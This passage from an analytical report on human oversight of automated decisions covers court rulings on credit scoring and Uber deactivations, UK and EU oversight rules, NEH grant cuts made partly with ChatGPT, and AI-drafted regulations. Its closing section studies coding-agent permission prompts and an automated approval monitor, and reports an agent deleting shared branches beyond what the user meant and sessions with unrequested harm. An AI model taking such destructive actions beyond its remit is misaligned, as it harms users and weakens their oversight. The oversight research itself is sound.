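SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. According to the judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and added that its customers made the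 actual decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court noticed that if only the lender counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it, and the lender could not explain a score whose workings it did not know. It asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the scoring itself fell under Article 22.

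In December 2023 the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. National Law Review notes that the court thereby rejected SCHUFA's defence that any harm came from the lender's independent decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would allow companies to circumvent Article 22. In this report's terms, SCHUFA could have effective authority over a loan although the lender had the formal authority.

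There was little evidence for that. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's statement that an insufficient score leads lenders to refuse "in almost all cases". When a national court refers a question, the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the facts to the national court, so neither OQ nor SCHUFA had to prove in Luxembourg how much the lender had relied on her score. The case then returned to Wiesbaden, where, according to the law firm Michalsons, the judges had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

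"Almost all cases" is an agreement rate with the same weakness as Poland's 99.4 percent. A bank that read every application carefully might refuse the same people because of their low incomes. The phrase also covers only low scores, so it doesn't show how often the bank refuses people with high ones.

An auditor with the bank's records could better estimate the score's influence by comparing applicants just below and just above the cut-off. Suppose the bank treats 60 out of 100 as sufficient, and it refuses 490 of 500 applicants who scored 59 (98 percent) and 150 of 500 who scored 60 (30 percent). People one point apart should have very similar finances, so the cut-off explains most of the 68-percentage-point gap, which has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the bank were deciding independently of the score, the two rates would be nearly equal. The auditor would learn little from this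 comparison about someone who scored 20, whom a careful banker might refuse anyway. The method also fails if applicants can raise their own scores just enough to reach the cut-off.

The bank holds the records for this test, but the ruling puts duties on SCHUFA. A scoring company therefore cannot tell whether Article 22 applies to it without knowing how its customers use its product.

### Uber: what the reviewers could show

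Uber's fraud software, which applied dozens of rules, flagged four drivers, and the company closed their accounts. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, two employees of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company deactivated a driver. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's output.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that three of the four decisions were nevertheless solely automated. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber had not told the court how its employees influenced those decisions. The judges also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court considered the reviews only a symbolic act. The fourth driver lost because Uber said it had interviewed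 the driver before the deactivation and nobody disputed this, which the judges found made real human intervention "sufficiently plausible".

Dutch civil procedure normally requires whoever relies on a fact to prove it, but the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully. In lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden law professor compares the two rules and asks whether the burden of proof had partly shifted. In practice, the drivers had to allege that nobody had really reviewed their cases, and Uber then had to explain in detail what its staff had done. The Californian patients who sued Cigna did not have this advantage.

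The ruling is better evidence of what Uber failed to explain than of what its employees did. Employees could have spent an hour on a driver's trip records without telephoning anyone. An interview doesn't prove influence either, since an employee can hold one after deciding. Dated notes and a list of the records each employee opened would have been more informative. So would the share of flagged drivers whom the team cleared, although a low share could also mean the software was usually right.

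Requiring two people to agree could be a real protection. If each reviewer would clear a share *c* of wrongly flagged drivers, and they judge independently, together they clear

1 − (1 − *c*)²

With *c* at 50 percent, two reviewers who decide independently clear 75 percent. If the second copies the first one's verdict, they clear only 50 percent, and if both approve everything, they clear nobody. An auditor should therefore check whether the second reviewer decided before seeing the first verdict, and whether both relied on the same summary.

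In a later and much larger case over Uber's treatment of drivers, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber's systems automatically suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently closed some if the ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," as Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports. The timing of the review matters because a suspended driver loses income even if a careful employee lifts the suspension a week later. Uber has appealed. According to Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber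 Stamp*, the company calls the fine disproportionate and says that people now take part in these decisions.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22 with new text in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since 5 February 2026. Under the new text, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

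The Act also relaxed the limits on solely automated decisions. Most are now lawful if the organisation informs the person, lets them make representations and challenge the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, published draft guidance in March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) recommends that the reviewer examine a decision while the review can still affect it, and have the ability and authority to change the outcome. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and should take the relevant data into account. The benefits official would probably meet this standard on Monday. On Friday she had the authority and training but took no data into account.

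The ICO applies its criteria to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. If an office re-reads a random tenth of its letters before sending them, the other nine tenths have no meaningful human involvement. An auditor can still use a random sample to check whether staff are reviewing every file. Designing the software does not count as involvement, so Poland's labour ministry could not have counted the officials who wrote its formula. The ICO also tells organisations to record how a person took part.

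One of the ICO's examples of meaningful human involvement is too generous. An employer's clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews "that data" before issuing a warning. But if the clock is ten minutes fast, the manager will see the same wrong times that triggered the flag. To catch the error, she needs another source, such as the worker's own account.

Organisations also have an incentive to describe their systems favourably. The ICO notes in the draft impact assessment for its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) that many label a system "decision support", which keeps it outside the rules on automated decisions. It infers that truly automated decisions are uncommon because people remain involved, but that inference needs evidence about what those people do. The ICO cites survey figures in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said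 they checked outputs and 2 percent reported no oversight, but these figures are self-reported.

The guidance may still change. Hogan Lovells (2026) had expected a final version that summer, but a report by the ICO (2026) dated 13 November described its work on automated decisions as "forthcoming". With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that specify whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. They could in principle accept a form of review that changes no outcomes.

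Britain's intelligence services are subject to a weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. Friday's official had sixty such opportunities and used none, so those decisions would not count as entirely automated under this test.

### Article 14 and the presumption of automation

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a duty to oversee the system itself. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits, evaluating creditworthiness and deciding whether to dismiss workers. For remote biometric identification,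 such as matching faces from a distance, two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The Act's original timetable applied Article 14 to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits, credit and employment. An auditor should check which date applies in the amended Act before holding an agency to Article 14.

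Baum and Laux argue that the two European rules concern different roles. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person without whom no decision can be issued. Article 14 requires someone outside the process who can correct it and is prepared to do so. The benefits official may have to do both jobs, approving each letter and watching for faults in the software that advises her. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem. An office could, for instance, give the oversight job to a colleague who signs no letters and looks for patterns across them.

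The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that operators may have the right to override a system but fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience. This is evidence against assuming that experts doing their own jobs are safe from automation bias.

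The EDPS proposes a presumption of automation where operators rely heavily on recommendations, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it decided alone and protect people accordingly. The paper doesn't interpret the law, so the presumption doesn't bind a court, but it would give an agency a reason to measure how much its staff rely on the software.

The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as involvement that improves the system's decisions. This definition combines influence with quality. Ben, the invented reviewer, influenced his office's decisions but made them worse, so his oversight would not count as meaningful.

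### Alerts at the American border

US federal agencies classify their own AI systems. Under an April 2025 policy from the White House budget office, a system is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Such systems need an impact assessment, trained staff, an appeal process and a way for the public to comment, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these.

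Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses the definition as a loophole. The policy presumed that several of the department's tools were high-impact, but the department declared that they were not, saying it did not fully rely on their outputs. Froude objects that nobody can review an output without being influenced by it.

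Her general objection goes too far. Allegheny's call workers saw scores that were too low and still investigated many of the families. Dane County's printout influenced bail but was hardly the main reason for most decisions. The policy's wording is better support for her view. An output can be one of several principal bases for a decision without anyone relying on it fully, so the department's reason rests on a stricter test than the policy's.

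Froude's best example is a surveillance tower made by the defence company Anduril. It scans the border, estimates whether a moving object is likely to be a person and alerts agents. DHS defends the system in its inventory, which Froude quotes, by saying that it only notifies agents when something it has learned to recognise is in view. Agents can look at the image and decide whether to go. But they can't scan the whole border themselves, and the tower sets their agenda by selecting which people come to their attention. A record of how agents treated each alert would not show this.

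The department could measure this influence by counting how many encounters begin with an alert, and how many encounters agents have along the same stretch when the tower is off for repairs. If encounters fall by 80 percent during outages, the alerts are a principal basis for sending agents out. The policy lets the agency classify the tower without publishing such figures, so outsiders have to find the evidence.

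### What the official knew about the software

English law has a different test, which applies even if a person really did make the decision. It is whether that person took reasonable steps to find out what they needed to know. In 1976 the House of Lords ruled on a dispute between the education secretary and the council of Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, but there was little time to choose pupils for them and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The secretary ordered the council to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish selection. Lord Diplock thought the secretary had failed the test because he knew about the threat but had not established whether the council could manage tolerably well without the teachers' help.

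Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, applies this duty to inquire to AI. Britain's new safeguards for automated decisions do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved, even if software strongly influenced the result. Huq argues that when software has had that much influence, a public authority should have inquired into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the recommendation.

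In the benefits office, the parallel to the teachers' threat would be an official who has heard that the software misreads short-term jobs but never asks how often. An auditor could check whether the authority, when it signed, had documents showing the error rate on such claims, the version tested and the date the results reached the people who relied on them.

English courts let an authority choose what inquiries to make and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with them. A claimant cannot win just by showing that more inquiry would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more irrational it is for the authority to know nothing about that system.

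The duty binds only public bodies, so it would not have helped the drivers against Uber. It also concerns what an office knows about its software, not whether staff influence the decisions. An office could commission an excellent study of its software, circulate the results and still sign every letter unread, and the study might even give staff a good reason not to read them.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

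In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and deciding when to overrule it. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because a promise of human review reassures the public and helps agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise justify. When a tool does harm, the blame can fall on the official who was supposed to catch the error, as in a moral crumple zone.

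Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, the agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then need to be able to review the justification, and a democratic body would have to approve or reject it.

The earlier cases support his suspicion of untested oversight more than his claim about human ability. Poland's counsellors and Cigna's doctors worked in conditions that made careful review rare or impossible. But Allegheny's workers, who had independent information about each family, did better than his account predicts. Whether people can oversee a tool depends on the office, so there is good reason to test each office.

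Proof in advance can take years to obtain. Dane County waited about seven years for the final report on its trial. Results can also go out of date, as Allegheny's may have done, so an agency would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the software or the workload.

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns defends human review on the grounds of individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits. A statistical model assesses a person by how similar people have turned out in the past. Someone in unusual circumstances needs a decision-maker who can recognise that a new fact matters, even if the model is more accurate on average. The Allegheny worker who knew that a high-scoring father was in jail recognised such a fact.

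The affected person can also enforce a right to review. Uber's drivers could go to court over their own accounts without first showing that the company's oversight failed in general. Under Green's proposal alone, their protection would have depended on how well someone had examined the system before they were flagged.

The defence still depends on someone reading the file, so it justifies the official's work on Monday but not counting Friday's signatures as review. Green's demand for evidence is therefore compatible with a right to individual review, provided that an agency pays for both. An agency that can't afford both should at least stop presenting an untested signature as a safeguard.

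### What an auditor could measure

Several of these tests do not quantify their key terms. The CJEU did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score, and the American policy does not say at what share of decisions an output becomes a principal basis. The measurements below can show how much influence a person or a system had, but a court or regulator still has to decide how much influence meets the legal test.

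| Test | Question | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Does the lender draw strongly on the score? | Refusal rates just above and just below the cut-off |
| Article 22 after Uber | Did staff really intervene before the decision took effect? | Records opened, dated notes, contact with the driver, and planted false flags |
| UK meaningful involvement | Could the reviewer change this decision, and did they consider the relevant data? | Time and documents per file, catch rate, and whether review came before the effect |
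| UK intelligence services | Did anyone have an opportunity to influence the result? | Whether the process includes a point at which a person can stop or change it |
| Article 14 | Can overseers understand, disregard and stop the system? | Catch rates on planted faults, false alarm rates, and timed drills in stopping the system |
| EDPS presumption | Do operators rely heavily on recommendations? | Agreement when staff see the recommendation, minus agreement when they do not |
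| US high-impact AI | Is the output a principal basis for the action? | Share of actions that begin with an alert, and the change when the system is off |
| Duty to inquire | Did the authority know enough about the system to rely on it? | Dated test results for similar cases, and proof that decision-makers had them |
| Green's proposal | Has the agency shown in advance that its oversight works? | Planted errors and randomised withholding before launch, repeated after major changes |

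## Cancelled humanities grants: tracing a decision through the record

Even if an agency has never tested its reviewers, its emails and spreadsheets may show who made a decision. A lawsuit in the United States made such a record public.

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, writers and institutions received letters ending their National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, which totaled over $100 million. The NEH is a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history and literature. The letters bore the name of Michael McDonald, its acting chairman. But two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit President Trump had created that January, had drawn up the list of grants to end, partly with ChatGPT.

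Scholarly associations and grant holders sued, and Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them on 7 May 2026. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026) held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to choose or direct them. She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not order it to pay out the grants.

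McMahon ruled without a trial, which American law allows only if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. Her findings are therefore firmer than those in the Cigna case, where the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. Outsiders can also check much of the evidence, because a plaintiff, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), has published exhibits and videos of depositions (sworn pretrial testimony).

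### From executive order to letter

NEH normally takes a long time to choose its grants. Panels of outside experts review the applications, staff make recommendations, a council of private citizens advises, and the chair decides. The agency had rarely ended a grant early. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cases, in which the recipients had broken their grants' terms.

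In 2025 it took less than three months to get from a presidential order on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) to the cancellations.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants and to identify recipients of DEI funding since January 2021, when Joe Biden took office. | The order |
| By 12 March | NEH staff rated the grants from those years high, medium, low or "not applicable" for DEI and related subjects. | Staff spreadsheet, Wolfson's deposition |
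| By 12 March | Justin Fox of DOGE searched grant descriptions for terms such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot". He sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". | Fox's spreadsheet and deposition |
| 12 March | Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh met McDonald and Wolfson. Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list called "Biden Grants", with 1,295 entries. | Email and spreadsheet |
| From 13 March | Wolfson sent DOGE the staff ratings. Fox put grant descriptions through ChatGPT and added its answers to the lists. | Spreadsheets, depositions |
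| 31 March | Fox told McDonald that "we'd prefer that you remain on our side". | Fox's message |
| 1 April | McDonald asked Fox to spare grants that had no DEI component, but added "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. | Email, Cavanaugh's deposition |
| 1–3 April | Fox sent the letters from an address outside the agency. McDonald had not typed the signature himself. | Letters, depositions |

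### The question put to ChatGPT

Fox asked ChatGPT about each grant, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain its answer in under 120 characters. He pasted the project's short description from NEH's spreadsheet below the question. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

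The question was whether a project related "at all" to diversity or inclusion. Much work in the humanities does, so the wording made a yes more likely. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, and discussions about Chinese American veterans. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature.

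McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests what Fox wanted and supplied it. That would require ChatGPT to have access to his earlier requests, for instance because he made them in one conversation. Her opinion does not record how he submitted them. The wording of the question alone could explain many of the odd answers.

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for marking it. McDonald received the reasons in a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and did not know that ChatGPT had written them.

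### Did the model choose the grants?

The strongest evidence that it did is that 1,057 of the cancelled grants were marked as DEI, and Cavanaugh agreed under oath that no DEI-related grant could be on the list to keep. Government lawyers also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers.

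The numbers are also evidence against the model being the decision-maker. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, of which 1,057 had a DEI mark and about 420 did not. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so the team cancelled about 91 percent of the roughly 460 unmarked grants. If the marked grants would have been cancelled at the same rate without their marks, the marks changed the outcome for only about 90 of them.

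This estimate is rough because marked and unmarked grants differed in subject, the marks were partly based on the staff ratings, and a long list of marked grants may have made it easier to cancel the rest. The estimate still shows why an auditor has to check what happened to the cases the software did not flag.

If a mark counts as a recommendation to cancel and no mark as a recommendation to keep, the team overrode about 28 percent of the recommendations. That is far above the rate in Poland's job centres, but every override seems to have been a decision to cancel a grant that had no mark.

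McMahon writes that the marked grants ended on the DEI basis "and that basis alone". This need not conflict with the estimate, because she was asking why officials acted, not what they would have done without the marks. Under the Constitution, their reason can make a cancellation unlawful even if they would have found another reason to cancel.

### Did the outside team choose them?

The timeline supports this account best. Fox had a list of objectionable grants before he met the agency's leaders, and Cavanaugh sent them the list of Biden-era grants on the day they met. Fox testified that he reviewed grants that staff had rated "not applicable" to put more of them "on the road to termination". He prepared the final lists, and shortly before the letters went out, he and Cavanaugh added more grants that staff had rated "not applicable". One grant DOGE added was for Holocaust education at a Catholic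 university, which McDonald considered neither DEI nor wasteful.

A wire story carried by TribLive reports that the team used ChatGPT "instead of drawing on" the staff ratings. Cavanaugh testified that the final list combined both, so the agency's staff had some influence on it. To find out how much, an investigator could count the cancelled grants that staff had rated "not applicable" but ChatGPT had marked.

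It is less clear that the team used ChatGPT as cover. Fox said he used it "to highlight why this grant may relate to DEI", so he was looking for reasons on only one side. But if the team had wanted the public to believe those reasons, it would probably have put them in the letters. The version McMahon reproduces does not mention DEI. It cites the president's agenda and an order to shrink the bureaucracy, and accuses every recipient of breaking the terms of the grant, though nobody had checked whether they had. Fox also defended several of ChatGPT's answers under oath, and he may have believed them. The record shows that ChatGPT supplied reasons for a selection the team had largely settled, but not that the team knew the reasons were false.

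### The government's account

According to the government, DOGE gave advice and McDonald made the decision. His name is on the letters, and other evidence also supports this account. An order of 26 February told agency heads to review grants in consultation with DOGE and to end them where appropriate and lawful. NEH staff had begun rating grants before Fox and Cavanaugh arrived. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", and he described the aim by saying "we wanted to start afresh". A new administration may also change what an agency pays for, and McMahon accepts this for future grants.

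McDonald also had some influence over which grants were kept. Techdirt's *DOGE Bro’s Grant Review Process Was Literally Just Asking ChatGPT* quotes the plaintiffs' complaint, which alleges that he could move a grant to the "keep" list only if it related to "America 250" or the "Garden of Heroes", two of the administration's initiatives. If so, he influenced a few dozen grants at most, under limits that also applied to others.

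McDonald's claim to have been the final decider fails a hoop test, because a final decider must be able to get his way when he disagrees. McDonald disagreed about some grants, and DOGE cancelled them anyway. His email of 1 April is better evidence than his testimony, because he wrote it a month before the first lawsuit and testified when the government was already defending itself. He might have written "it's your decision" to avoid blame for an unpopular act, but Cavanaugh confirmed, to the detriment of his own side, that he and Fox had rejected the request.

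Two NEH officials told grantees that DOGE had cancelled their awards. McMahon cites both messages, but they are weaker evidence than they look. One of the officials added that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening", so he can't have seen who decided.

Nobody knows what would have happened if McDonald had refused the use of his name. Fox had written "let us know if you're no longer interested", which suggests the team would have gone ahead. McDonald also had reason to fear for his job. His predecessor, Shelly Lowe, had left on 12 March at Trump's direction, according to the wire story.

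The record is also missing messages from the weeks before the cancellations. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and the plaintiffs could not recover the missing messages. McMahon declined to penalise the government, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to obstruct the lawsuit.

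Those messages matter more for tracing the decision than they did to the court. Fox had told McDonald of "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that the White House applied no such pressure and that the phrase was a tactic to speed things up. He also said he used Signal only for limited updates to DOGE's leaders. If his testimony is true, he and Fox chose which grants to cancel, but the surviving documents can't rule out that somebody above them did.

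### Approval at the end of the process

Unlike Friday's benefits official, McDonald noticed errors in the material he was given. He objected to cancelling grants whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, and in his deposition he called one rationale a mischaracterisation of the project. An auditor who counted the errors he noticed would give him some credit. But his objections didn't stop the cancellations, so his catch rate on the disputed grants was still close to zero.

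Even a real veto would have come late in the process. The January order had already set the period and made DEI a ground for cancellation. It also required every agency to send the White House budget office a list of grantees funded to advance DEI, according to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026). Fox then widened the criterion by asking whether a project related to DEI "at all". This was agenda-setting, because it determined which grants McDonald had to defend.

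The spreadsheet also limited what he could learn. For each project, it listed a short description and a one-line reason, but not the expert reviews that had won the project its grant. Reading all 1,477 entries at one minute each would have taken about 25 hours. To save a grant that experts had already judged worth funding, he had to show why it should be an exception.

### Federal rules drafted with Gemini

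Each grant on a list is a separate yes-or-no decision, so an investigator can trace each one. This is harder with a regulation, where AI can influence every sentence. ProPublica's *Transportation Department Plans to Use AI to Write Regulations* (2026) reported in January that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft its rules with AI. The story drew on department records and interviews with six staff members.

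The department had demonstrated Google's Gemini to its rule writers in December 2025. Gemini produced a proposed rule within minutes, but its output often lacked legally required text, according to Auto Connected Car News' *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026). Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said that getting a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*. Some staff were alarmed because a mistake in a transport rule can kill people, and one told ProPublica that the plan "seems wildly irresponsible".

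Engadget also reports that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Little public evidence shows how far the department has taken the plan since.

*Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) quotes the expectation that AI could do "80% to 90%" of the work of writing a regulation. That figure is an estimate of labour saved. It doesn't show who would decide what the rules require, because an official can settle the most important question in a regulation by changing a few words.

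### When 90 percent of the words survive

Text reuse analysis would compare Gemini's draft with the final rule. A program can split both texts into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and calculate

reuse = number of the final rule's sequences that also occur in the draft / number of sequences in the final rule

Suppose the AI drafts this rule for bus companies:

> A bus operator must inspect the brakes of every bus at least once every 30 days and keep a written record of each inspection for two years. A bus with a brake defect may carry passengers until the next inspection.

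An official keeps the first sentence and changes the second:

> A bus with a brake defect must not carry passengers until fully repaired.

The official changed the AI's draft so that a bus with faulty brakes can't carry passengers until it is repaired, though the draft would have allowed it to carry them for up to another 30 days. The final rule still contains 36 of the draft's 40 words (90 percent) and 29 of its 36 five-word sequences (81 percent), and either figure on its own suggests that the AI wrote the rule and the official tidied it up.

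Reuse can also fall close to zero if the official rephrases every sentence without changing the duties. An auditor should therefore use the program to find the changes and then compare the two texts duty by duty, checking who must do what, by when and with what exceptions.

The 36 surviving words are not all evidence of the AI's influence either. The 30-day interval may come from an older regulation that the official would have copied without the AI. The auditor can check this by adding that regulation to the comparison. If the interval is new, the auditor needs to know what the official had in mind before seeing the draft, which a short note written before the first prompt would show.

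Comparing texts also can't reveal what both leave out. If the AI never mentioned emergency exits and the official didn't think of them, the program can't detect the omission. Checking the texts against a list of issues drawn up before the drafting began would reveal it.

An official may also influence a rule by choosing among drafts. If she asks for five and picks the only one that keeps unsafe buses off the road, the AI wrote every word of the final rule, but she made the decision that mattered. The auditor can see this only if the office has kept the other four drafts.

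For a real regulation, lawyers, other agencies and members of the public may also propose changes between the first draft and the final rule, so the auditor has to compare each version with the one before it. If she compares only the first and last versions, she may credit the official with a change that a bus company requested.

### Records that a trace needs

The NEH lawsuit turned up some of the necessary records but not others.

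| Record | What it can show | In the NEH case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and the text supplied with them | What the AI was asked and what information it lacked | Both survived in a spreadsheet |
| Every output, including repeats | Whether staff kept asking until they got the answer they wanted | Answers survived, but McMahon does not mention any repeats |
| Model version, settings and earlier messages in the conversation | Whether an auditor can rerun the request under the same conditions | McMahon's opinion gives none of these |
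| Dated versions, with the name of each editor | Who changed what, and after which objection | Several versions of the list survived |
| Discarded options, with reasons | Which choices the approver never saw | The list of spared grants survived, but McDonald could not explain some of the choices |
| Objections and replies in every channel | Whether the approver could change the result | McDonald's email survived, but Signal messages were lost |

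An office should save these records automatically as the work happens. An official who writes down her prompt from memory a month later may leave out words that mattered, such as "at all" in Fox's question.

Outsiders also need access to the records. The government at first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the NEH decision. They did not show who had selected the grants or by what criteria, and contained nothing about the keyword searches or ChatGPT. After the court ordered the government to add what was missing, the government produced about 3,700 more documents. Anyone who had seen only the first 27 and the letters would have had little reason to doubt that McDonald made the decision.

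## Coding agents at AI companies: approval by exception

A court had to order the government to hand over most of the records on the cancelled grants. Companies that make coding agents already hold comparable records for millions of working sessions, including which actions people approved, refused or interrupted. In 2026 Anthropic published counts from its own records and the results of a test that used deliberately planted errors.

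A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to change files and run commands on a computer. A programmer types a request, such as "fix the login error". The agent reads some files, edits one, runs a test and uses the result to choose its next step. It repeats this until it finishes or asks a question, or until the programmer interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts this stretch of work as one turn. In Claude Code, the agent built around Anthropic's model Claude, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

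Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original settings. Before every command and file change, Claude Code displayed the proposed action in a permission prompt and waited for the user to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of what a prompt can prevent. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (disused versions of the code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine.

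### Approving 97 percent of prompts

The same post reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them.

The rate also leaves out the least supervised work, in which commands run without a prompt for anyone to approve. A quarter of sessions start with all prompts switched off, and nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking.

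Users are willing to disagree with Claude at other moments, and they reject 39 percent of the plans it presents before starting work. A programmer usually has opinions about how to fix the login error, whereas an approval prompt shows her one command in the middle of the job and may be the eightieth she has seen that day.

To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect, so the test put nothing at risk. Each tester saw only one such command and had no chance to learn to expect them. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, a program that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The totals it published give this table:

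| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, compared with 89 percent for auto mode. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The bottom rows show how often the testers caught what auto mode missed. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode wrongly allowed, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's. Using both together would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

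The test may understate how well programmers protect their own work, because the testers used a practice environment, where approving a command that wipes a database does no real damage. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have the opposite effect. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. If they refused 3 percent, as ordinary users do, their sensitivity was about 0.8, similar to the rough estimate for Allegheny's staff when the score was too low. People with that sensitivity could catch 80 percent of dangerous commands only by refusing about half of the harmless ones, so telling them to be stricter would make the tool unusable without making them much better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones.

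Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. Among the business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25 percent more code changes, and the company made it the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans on 14 August. A second comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

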